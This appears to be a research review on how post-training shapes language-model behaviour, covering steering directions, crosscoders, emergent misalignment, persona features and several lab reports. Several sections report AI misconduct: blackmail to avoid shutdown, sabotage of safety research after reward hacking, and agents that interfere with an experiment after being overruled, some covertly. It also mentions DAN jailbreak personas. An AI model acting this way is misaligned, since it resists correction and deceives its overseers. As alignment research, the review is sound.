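*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that steering can make distilled DeepSeek models backtrack more often. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues asked whether the steering direction existed before distillation. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the same model after training on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1.

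The distilled model wrote 300 reasoning traces, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. The researchers then ran both models over these traces and compared the activations just before backtracking with the average over the traces. The most useful activations came 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. A direction taken from that point can't simply reflect the word "Wait", because the model has not written it yet.

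The directions from the two models were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 would mean they were parallel). When the team added the base model's direction to the distilled model, the distilled model wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as often as when they added its own direction. But neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model's direction also did not directly raise the scores of words such as "wait" and "but", so it probably represents something more abstract that the distilled model uses as a cue to backtrack.

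Ward and colleagues did not identify what the direction represents. It was active in many places where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it, so it is at most one part of the mechanism. Adding random noise also made the distilled model write "wait" somewhat more often, though adding the direction had a much larger effect. The result comes from a single pair of models. Because distillation uses SFT, the result also does not show what reinforcement learning would have done.

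### Old parts, new connections

Finding a direction from the base model in a post-trained model is therefore not enough to show that the behaviour was already present. A behaviour depends on what activates the direction and on what the direction then causes, and post-training can change either. It can therefore create a new behaviour by connecting parts that the base model already had.

In the backtracking experiment, the old direction gained a new effect. The change in the refusal experiments is closer to amplification, because the base model already refused about a fifth of the harmful requests and post-training seems to have added a more reliable trigger. For backtracking, the internal evidence can't show whether post-training amplified the behaviour or created it. Steering never made Llama 3.1 8B backtrack, but in the earlier Countdown experiment a smaller Llama model occasionally backtracked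 without steering. Repeated sampling would be needed to show how rare the behaviour was.

The same problem arises with dispositions and objectives. To predict crime stories, a base model probably has to represent whether a character is being watched, because a thief often waits for the guard to leave. Suppose post-training connects this representation to whether the model itself follows a user's rules. A researcher would find the same representation before and after post-training, but the tendency to break rules when nobody is watching would be new. Likewise, a villain feature like those researchers have linked to broad misalignment could come from pretraining, even if its influence on the assistant comes from post-training.

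### A base model that borrows another model's timing

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reconstruct the effects of post-training directly. A "thinking model", in their terms, is a model trained to reason at length before answering. They hypothesized that the base model can already carry out each type of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting an intermediate goal, and that the thinking model has learned when to use each one.

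To find the types of reasoning step, they averaged a thinking model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few learned directions. They limited it to between 5 and 15 directions so that each would represent a broad type of step. For each type, they then trained a steering direction in the base model to make its next token match the thinking model's at positions where the two disagreed.

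In the resulting hybrid, the base model generates the text while the thinking model processes the same text. If both predict the same next token, the hybrid uses it. If the predictions differ, the autoencoder uses the thinking model's activations to pick a type of step, and the hybrid adds the matching direction to the base model's activations. A small extra network, trained along with the directions, sets how strongly each direction is added.

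The team built nine hybrids and measured how much of the gap between base and thinking model each one closed:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (thinking model − base)

For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% across three mathematics tests while steering only about 5–12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report that the hybrids recovered 11% for distilled models, but their published scores for the four distilled models average about 8%. The average reaches 11% only if we include QwQ-32B, which its developers trained with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

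Three of the nine hybrids used the same base model, Qwen2.5 32B, which makes them the fairest comparison. The table gives their MATH-500 results in per cent.

| Thinking model | Post-training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |
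| QwQ-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 |

The team also tested whether the hybrid needed each of its parts. Averaged over two tests, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap for the 1.5B and 32B reinforcement-learning models. Choosing the type of step at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the trained directions with random ones made the hybrids worse than the base models. The improvement therefore depends on specific directions rather than on any disturbance of the base model.

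The experiment supports reuse, but reasoning may not explain the whole gap between the untrained and trained models. On GSM8K, the untrained 32B model scored 69.5%, slightly below the untrained 7B model's 71.5%. A model over four times as large should do better on school-level problems, so some of its errors may come from formatting or from failing to finish within the 2,048-token limit. Steering could fix those problems without improving the reasoning. On the two harder tests, the 7B and 32B hybrids recovered only about 50–60% of the gap.

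The thinking model also supplies a lot of information while the hybrid is writing. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens and the hybrid steers 25 of them. Choosing one of ten types of step at each position takes about 83 bits, and choosing the positions takes up to about 140 more. Each signal only pushes the base model towards a type of step, so the signals can't specify an answer, but they could convey much of the strategy for solving the problem. If the base model can't time these steps itself, knowing when to use each one may be most of the new ability.

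The low recovery for distilled models may mean that distillation teaches types of step that the base model lacked, as Venhoff and colleagues believe. They acknowledge that their method may instead be worse at finding the right directions for these models. One of their distilled pairs was the pair that Ward and colleagues studied, and its hybrid scored no more than a point above the base model on any test. The two results are consistent, because in both cases steering the base model failed to reproduce what distillation had taught, even though the base and distilled models shared a relevant direction.

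### Attention heads that appear after training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) report in *Thinking Sparks!* that post-training does add components. They studied attention heads, the parts of a network that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They estimated how much each connection in the network affects the output and called the most important ones the model's reasoning circuit. A head is "emergent" if it belongs to the circuit after training but not before.

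SFT on reasoning traces added many heads to the circuit. About half of them appeared within the first 100 training steps, and most stayed until the end. GRPO added fewer heads in the Qwen model, and these appeared and disappeared as the reward fluctuated. Park and colleagues conclude that SFT builds new pathways, while GRPO mostly makes better use of existing ones. This matches the difference between distillation and reinforcement learning in the hybrid experiment.

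To test whether the emergent heads matter, the team switched off 5 to 10 of them at a time. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, this lowered the score on AMC, a mathematics competition, from 66.2% to 59.0%, but switching off heads found only in the original model's circuit lowered it further, to 53.0%. In the 7B version, switching off the emergent heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The result was clearest in the team's own SFT run, where switching off about 10 emergent heads often reduced scores to nearly zero.

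Such a collapse shows that the trained model depends on those heads, but not that training created what they do. Every head existed in the starting model, and a head counts as emergent once its importance passes a threshold. The team also built the starting model's circuit from the opening of an ordinary answer and the trained model's from the opening of a reasoning trace, so some heads may have entered the circuit because the text was different.

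One of the paper's experiments suggests that some of these heads already affected the model's answers before GRPO began. The researchers took heads that had emerged after 100 steps of GRPO and halved their activity in the starting model. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, or from four problems to one, while its scores on two other mathematics tests rose. The starting models were also Instruct versions, so even a head with no earlier role could be new only relative to a model that had already been post-trained.

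### Features specific to chat models

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) looked for concepts that only the post-trained model represents. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It learns a shared dictionary of features, each with one direction for the base model and another for the chat model. A feature whose base-model direction has zero length contributes nothing to reconstructing the base model's activations, so earlier researchers had taken such features to be specific to the chat model.

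That inference was often wrong. The original training method penalises the length of each direction to keep the dictionary simple. If a concept is present but weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink the base model's direction for it to zero. The crosscoder can also represent one concept as two features, one for each model, which makes the chat model's feature look new. The team found pairs of supposedly exclusive features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

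To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues tested how well the direction of each supposedly chat-only feature could account for the base model's activations. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer. The original method found 3,176 chat-only features, and most failed the test. They then trained a crosscoder that limits how many features can be active at once instead of penalising the length of their directions. It found fewer chat-only features by the zero-length criterion, but most were specific to the chat model.

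Several of these features relate to how an assistant tends to behave. One responds when a user states something false, and another responds to requests for harmful instructions. A third responds to stereotypes, and is active for "I really don't like french people!" but not for a question about building a bomb. About 40% of the chat-only features respond mainly to the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

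The features also affect what the chat model writes. The team replaced the chat model's activations at the middle layer with the base model's, then added features back and measured how close the output came to the real chat model's. Near the start of a response, adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features reduced the difference by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. Over full responses, even adding the whole dictionary reduced the difference by only 59%, so the dictionary leaves out much of what chat training changed.

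Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different text. For example, one chat-only feature responds to questions about personal experience, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Chat training may have created a new feature for questions about the assistant itself, or it may have changed a pretrained feature for questions about feelings so that it responds mainly when the user addresses the assistant.

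## Fine-tuning experiments on character and values

Post-training affects both what a model can do and how it tends to behave. It may make an assistant more honest, more flattering or more hostile. Researchers study these tendencies by changing the training and then measuring how the assistant behaves in situations the training did not cover.

### The persona selection model

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, published in February 2026, sets out a theory of where an assistant's character comes from. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, a model has to represent the people speaking, so during pretraining it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. With a suitable prompt, like the one Lin and colleagues wrote, a base model can already play one of them, the "Assistant" in a dialogue with a user. According to Anthropic, post-training refines this character,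 for example by making it more knowledgeable and helpful, but the Assistant remains a simulated, human-like persona, roughly within the range learned in pretraining.

We can write this as a Bayesian update, much as Korbak and colleagues did for RLHF. Let P(c) be the probability that the Assistant is character c. Training on a response y to a prompt x changes this to

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c)

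Fine-tuning a model on a response makes characters who would have given that response more probable. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious and 99% that it is well-meaning, and that a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to write a certain piece of flawed code. Training on one such example raises the probability of malice to about 9%, and a second raises it to about 50%. The Assistant would then behave more maliciously in general, including in conversations unrelated to code.

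Under the theory, post-training can teach new skills. No character in the pretraining text knows the syntax that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, uses to call tools, so the model has to learn it in post-training, as something the Assistant knows. Anthropic is confident that personas explain an important part of how current assistants behave, but leaves open whether post-training also gives the model goals that don't belong to any simulated character, and whether the theory will become less accurate as post-training gets longer and more intensive.

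### Insecure code

Much of the evidence comes from an effect that Betley and colleagues described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. In one example, a user wants to finish a program that receives patients' insurance details. The assistant's code loads the incoming data with a Python function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data.

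After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear in models trained on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes.

According to the persona theory, a programmer who writes insecure code on request is only being helpful, so those examples are not evidence of malice. A simpler possible explanation is that the model learned to write insecure code only when a user asks for it, and the test questions contained no such request. The control shows that the context of a response affects what a model learns from it, but not that the model learns by inferring a character.

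Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it beyond code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They tested each copy on 44 prompts and counted a response as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers produced broad misalignment in every field, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

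Partly wrong training data was enough to cause misalignment. With health advice, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong, while with code it took 75%.

Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Misalignment increased during training. This is better evidence for amplification than training on text that another model wrote to be wrong, because every sentence of such text may carry traces of that aim, whereas a reward is only one number per response. Wang and colleagues suggest that a misaligned character is "easy to specify" because the model already represents one. Some of the trained models took on the role of "DAN" in their written reasoning. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a character that people use in prompts to get round a chatbot's rules. The name was not part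 of the reward, so it must have come from earlier training.

### Did the model just lose its safety training?

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead offers the explanation that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety alignment. If this were the whole explanation, a model without safety training should be unaffected, because it would have no safety alignment to erode.

Wang and colleagues tested this with "helpful-only" models, which OpenAI had trained without teaching them to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the helpful-only GPT-4o scored 7% on their misalignment measure because of faults in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not broadly malicious. After training on wrong answers, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same training. Losing the tendency to refuse therefore can't explain the effect, although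 the helpful-only model might have lost some other part of its character as an assistant.

Under reinforcement learning, the helpful-only version of o3-mini became more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model trains on its own responses. This fits the sampling limit, since there are few malicious responses to reinforce if the model rarely produces them.

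The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps of four examples each. Secure code reduced its misaligned responses to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. So few examples could hardly have rebuilt the Assistant's character from nothing, so most of it had presumably survived the training on insecure code. But the copy trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the copy trained on secure code, so some of that habit remained after most of the broader misalignment had gone.

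### Villains and sarcasm in the network

To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on part of the model's pretraining text. They selected the 1,000 of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features whose activity increased most after GPT-4o was trained on wrong answers. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

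They called the strongest of these the "toxic persona" feature. In web text like that used in pretraining, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat records, it was also active on prompts that try to get round a model's rules by giving it a persona. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies made them less misaligned.

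Several of the other features responded to sarcasm, including one that was most active on long passages of satirical bad advice. The features had different effects. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. The fine-tuned models also misbehaved in different ways, with those trained on obviously wrong answers giving more absurd responses than those trained on subtly wrong ones.

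These findings favour reuse partly because the team searched with an autoencoder trained on pretraining text. Such an autoencoder finds features that pretraining text activates, so it could easily miss one that fine-tuning had created. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuning was brief and that longer post-training may require tools such as crosscoders.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Misalignment training strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. The persona and erosion accounts may therefore both be partly right. Steering with single features made up to 62% of an aligned model's responses misaligned, and could also return misaligned models almost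 to their original rates of misalignment. When the team searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the features came from such stories, but confirming it would require removing the stories from the data and pretraining the model again.

Other researchers start from a named trait instead of a misaligned model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) cites the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 called itself Sydney, declared its love for users and threatened blackmail. To find the direction for a trait, researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and compare the activations. *Persona vectors* reports directions for evil, sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree) and making things up, which the researchers used to monitor these traits and to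 predict and control changes in personality.

These directions may also explain why the misalignment spreads. A model could in principle learn to write bad code without changing in other ways, but *Where is the Mind?* (2026) cites evidence that training reduces the loss faster by moving the model along a general persona direction than by learning the narrow behaviour alone.

Persona directions exist before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that they change most during early pretraining and continue to be refined until the end. In texts expressing the evil persona, the share of sadism (harm done for pleasure) grew early on, while attacks provoked by a challenge remained rare. Lu and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models also have a direction separating Assistant-like characters from others. After post-training, the Assistant is at one end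 of this direction, near helpful human professionals.

Whether GPT-4o's misalignment was "already present" depends on what we mean by misalignment. GPT-4o could portray a villain before this training, but it did not behave like one as an assistant. Training on bad car advice amplified the villain persona, which gave the assistant a disposition it had lacked. We can't tell from separate answers to 44 prompts whether the training also gave it an objective.

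### Old bird names

The effect also occurs without malice. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved in other contexts as if it were living in the 19th century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and could claim that the United States had 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889.

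A list of bird names contains none of these facts, so the model must have learned them in pretraining. Safety training is also irrelevant, because believing that the US has 38 states is not harmful. This makes the experiment cleaner evidence for the persona theory than the insecure code experiment.

The same team trained a model to respond like the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the evil Terminator from that film. Fine-tuning can therefore link a disposition to a cue that never appeared in the fine-tuning data, and a test of the model's dispositions that didn't mention the date might have found only the good character.

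### Learning to cheat

Insecure code and bad advice are artificial training data, but models sometimes learn to cheat, or "reward hack", in ordinary reinforcement learning. For example, a model might get a reward for writing a program that detects the tests and prints the expected answers without solving the problem.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Sabotage comes closer to showing that a model has an objective than a hostile answer to a question does, because the model acts on its situation.

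When Anthropic's researchers explicitly asked the model to cheat during training, it still learned to cheat but no longer became broadly misaligned. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play. As in the control where the insecure code was requested, the model may simply have learned to cheat only when asked.

Training rewarded the same kind of cheating whether or not it was requested, but the models behaved differently outside the training tasks. The mathematics of training allows this difference.

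Wang and colleagues found a weaker effect when they trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. The model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, which measured openly malicious answers, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was also more active. The two companies used different models and tasks, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Both results suggest that rewarding a model for cheating can make it dishonest in other ways.

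### Swapping the fine-tuning data

The experiments described so far vary the fine-tuning but keep the base model fixed. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) varied both in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, a study of 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. In anchoring, for example, a model that has just been asked whether it will allocate more than 74% of a budget may then choose a higher figure than it otherwise would. They scored each bias from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic effect and a negative score means the opposite of the usual human bias.

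The experiments used two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, which their developers had fine-tuned on different instruction data. The table shows three of the biases in the original models. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes. Belief bias is judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable.

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
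|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The team then fine-tuned each base model on both sets of instruction data, three times per set with different random seeds. For the certainty effect and for belief bias on valid arguments, most models based on OLMo kept negative scores and most based on T5 kept positive ones, regardless of the data. If the biases came from the instruction data, swapping the data should have reversed this pattern.

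The researchers also treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with the same base were on average about 11% closer to one another than to the other models, while models with the same instruction data were about 4% closer. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining.

The base model clearly mattered more than the instruction data in this comparison, but the groups overlapped a great deal. Grouping by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.10 and grouping by instruction data gave 0.03, where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones. T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture, so the difference may not come only from their pretraining data. A second comparison, with versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, showed the same pattern. Those two models have similar architectures, which makes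 pretraining data a more likely explanation there.

The table also shows that the base models had almost none of these biases, so fine-tuning did more than make a visible bias more frequent. Itzhak and colleagues suppose that pretraining leaves a "latent" bias that fine-tuning brings out. In other words, pretraining affected how each model would respond to later training. Their instruction data was meant to teach general helpfulness, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining would prevail over data designed to instil or remove a particular bias.

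### Changing the pretraining text

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied the influence of pretraining more directly, by varying how much of the pretraining text described AI systems behaving well or badly. The assistant behaved worse when more of the text described bad behaviour and better when more of it described good behaviour. This difference remained after post-training.

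This supports the persona theory, which predicts that the Assistant will resemble the AI characters in its pretraining data because it learns early in post-training that it is an AI. Anthropic mentions the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as characters developers would rather the Assistant not resemble, and recommends adding more positive role models to the training data.

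Training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can also change how it behaves, even without demonstrations. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When prompted to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although no training example had shown Pangolin doing so. The model could already write German, but it learned to associate German with Pangolin from the new text.

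Both experiments show that text about a character can change an assistant's dispositions, and developers can supply such text during pretraining or post-training. Neither experiment shows that post-training can only select from what pretraining provides.

### Could the theory explain the opposite result?

In the public discussion of the persona theory, one critic objected that it could have explained the opposite results just as easily. If models trained on insecure code had remained friendly, supporters could have said that the theory predicted this, since most people who write such code are careless or poorly trained, and few are malicious. The critic argued that successfully predicting surprising results would be worth much more than explaining them afterward.

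One of the theory's authors replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary mistakes. He estimated that about a sixth contain an unrequested command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file. He also argued that the fine-tuned model should be compared with the same model before fine-tuning. Malice may be rare among people who write bad code, but if it is more common among them than among other people, the theory predicts that fine-tuning will increase it in the model. He added that emergent misalignment had persuaded him and others to take the persona view more seriously, so they had not looked for evidence to fit a view they already held.

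The reply supports the direction of the prediction, but not its size. Suppose a malicious author is only 1% more likely than a careless one to write each example. Over 6,000 independent examples, this multiplies the odds of malice by 1.01^6000, or about 10^26. A literal Bayesian update would therefore make the Assistant almost certainly malicious. If the careless author were slightly more likely to write each example, the update would make malice almost impossible. Real models fall between these extremes. The theory's author says that broadly malicious behaviour is quite rare in them, though more common than before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning evidently doesn't follow the formula exactly, and without a better formula, the theory can't be used to predict how far a disposition will spread.

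The bird experiment is harder to explain away because, as the critic conceded, it would be a stretch to find a large group of modern people who use archaic bird names. But Betley and colleagues point out that their own explanation is post hoc, and that explaining a result is different from predicting how a model will generalise from a new dataset. In a fairer test, researchers would write down their predictions for several new datasets before training any models.

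### Goals outside the character

Even if the theory is right about the Assistant, something else in the network might also influence what the model does. One view is that the network has no aims of its own and only simulates the Assistant, much as an operating system runs a program. The opposite view is that the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. A popular cartoon depicts this second view as an alien monster holding up a friendly mask.

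An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users in conversation. It could learn to try one personality, see how the user reacts, and switch if the user seems bored. None of the personalities would have to want to keep the user talking, but the system as a whole would work towards that outcome. Post-training would have created this objective, even if every character came from pretraining.

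Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which the user tosses a coin to choose between a task the model usually prefers and one it usually avoids, then had the model continue the user's message. It continued with "heads", which led to the preferred task, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. The base model did not show this bias, so post-training had changed how the model predicted an event in a message that the Assistant was not writing. This hints at an influence outside the Assistant, but it is not clear evidence of a separate goal, because the model may still have been treating the whole conversation as a text by an Assistant-like author.

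### Whether long training distorts the character

On a rival view, the Assistant starts as a pretrained persona, but enough reinforcement learning will turn it into something different. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how this could happen. In the scenario, a company succeeds in training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest. Training on long, difficult tasks then slowly changes what "honest" means to the model, so that a convenient phrase no longer counts as a lie. The model also comes to treat some dishonesty as acceptable if it helps to finish a task.

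The model's goals change too. At first, it gathers information and resources because they help it assist people. Reasoning back to that purpose every time takes computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes the step, and the model comes to pursue information and resources for their own sake. Further training eventually makes the original character unrecognisable. One participant in the discussion compared this to how a bat's wing and a whale's flipper developed from the same ancestral limb.

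As with long chains of reasoning, each step in this scenario could slightly amplify something the model already does, while the result is an objective that no character in the pretraining text had. But *AI 2027* is a forecast, and nobody has shown a language model going through the whole process.

The persona theory gives two reasons to expect the character to survive training. The model can already pursue goals flexibly by simulating a persona, so training will probably reuse that ability before building another. Most post-training also consists of conversations that a knowledgeable and helpful person could have. These reasons would be weaker for a model trained to run factories from sensor readings, because few characters in books or on web pages do that work.

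They also say they did not find that the theory predicted behaviour less well during 2025, although post-training grew substantially that year. This is an impression rather than a measurement. To test it, researchers could save a model at several points in a long run of reinforcement learning, measure its dispositions each time, and check whether any character the base model can simulate still behaves like the saved model.

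## What laboratories report about their released models

Developers can examine a commercial model at several points in its training, which outsiders can rarely do. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of where some of their models' habits came from. The companies chose which habits to explain and which results to release, but outsiders have little other evidence about the models that people use.

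### Blackmail by Claude 4

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies as agents in invented dilemmas. In one, the AI learns from emails that a man is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026), Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs.

The longer technical version of *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses three possible explanations for Claude's unwanted behaviour. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless may have rewarded that behaviour by accident. The behaviour may have been a side effect of training for other purposes, such as coding. Or safety training may have left gaps, where Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI.

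They conclude that gaps in safety training were largely responsible for the blackmail. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of conversations without tools, but the blackmail test required the model to use tools. If they are right, post-training failed to remove the behavior, rather than amplifying or creating it.

In a test of whether Claude Sonnet 4 would sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name, chosen at random. It still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character, as the persona selection model would predict.

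The team then tried to change the model's expectations about AI with synthetic document fine-tuning. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. The model behaved better in the tests than a copy that had only the chat training, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. A larger set of documents about the constitution, with many positive stories, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

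The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of them with SDF, and trained them all in environments that target harmlessness. The versions that started out better aligned remained so throughout.

### From the cure back to the cause

The documents cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, which reduces the odds by a factor of about eight. They could have had this effect whether the original tendency came from science fiction, from stories about human blackmailers or from an earlier stage of post-training, so we can't infer the source from their success.

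The distinction matters because Anthropic also claimed more specifically, on social media, that the blackmail came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* argues that two other explanations fit the data equally well. ("Hyperstition" is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about.) Claude may have cast itself as a disgruntled human employee in a plot that plainly called for blackmail. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power, and it worked out that blackmail would serve that drive. In either case, a large number of positive stories could have overwhelmed the tendency.

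One participant in the discussion replied that what caused Claude's blackmail is a separate question from how to stop it. On this view, the stories are still some evidence about the cause, because they show that a model's expectations from pretraining-style text continue to affect its behaviour after chat training.

The blackmail rate before the intervention is better evidence. In one of the SDF experiments, the comparison model blackmailed in over 60% of runs after only pretraining and fine-tuning on ordinary chats. It had not yet been through any reinforcement learning of its own, so the blackmail didn't require a drive for power learned that way. The chats came from the data of a production reinforcement learning run and might have passed something on, but the set was small and covered general topics.

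This makes pretraining a likely source, though not necessarily the stories about evil AI in the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning may still have made Claude 4 itself worse. Kutasov and colleagues reject the first two explanations partly because misalignment fell during their reinforcement learning runs. But those runs used only harmlessness environments, so they couldn't reveal a side effect of training on coding. Running the blackmail test at saved points throughout Claude 4's own training would be more informative.

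The blackmail is also weak evidence that training gave Claude an objective. In a transcript that Kutasov and colleagues publish, the model writes that its primary goal is to serve American interests and that a shutdown would end its ability to do so. But the scenario had supplied that goal, and the model contributed a disposition to pursue it through blackmail.

### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, on average, in three tests involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

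| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In one example from the advice data, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The assistant discusses the risks but declines to choose a number, because the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid. Training on 3 million tokens of such conversations, which look nothing like the tests, helped as much as training on 85 million tokens of data that closely imitated the tests.

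Sonnet 4 also wrote this advice, drafting the responses and then rewriting them with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. Without the rewriting step, the misalignment rate was 19%. So the model could already reason this way with the right prompt, and training made it do so without one. This is amplification, although the constitution came from outside the model.

Training on the resistance data improved the test scores more than it improved the model's broader disposition. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such data, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

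Anthropic reports perfect scores on the blackmail test for its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, but such a score doesn't mean that a model will always defer to people. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for other failures in newer models. In one scenario, an AI agent objects to an experiment out of concern for another model's welfare, and the project's leader overrules it. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered with the experiment in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 5, though they told the team each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20. Lynch and colleagues designed the scenario to find failures, so these rates don't estimate how often models interfere in ordinary use.

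Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. Good documents can change the character a model starts with, but a badly designed reward can still change that character later.

### How goblins became a habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a much less harmful habit to such a reward. OpenAI's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

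With GPT-5.4, the company noticed that goblin mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, whose prompt included an instruction to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

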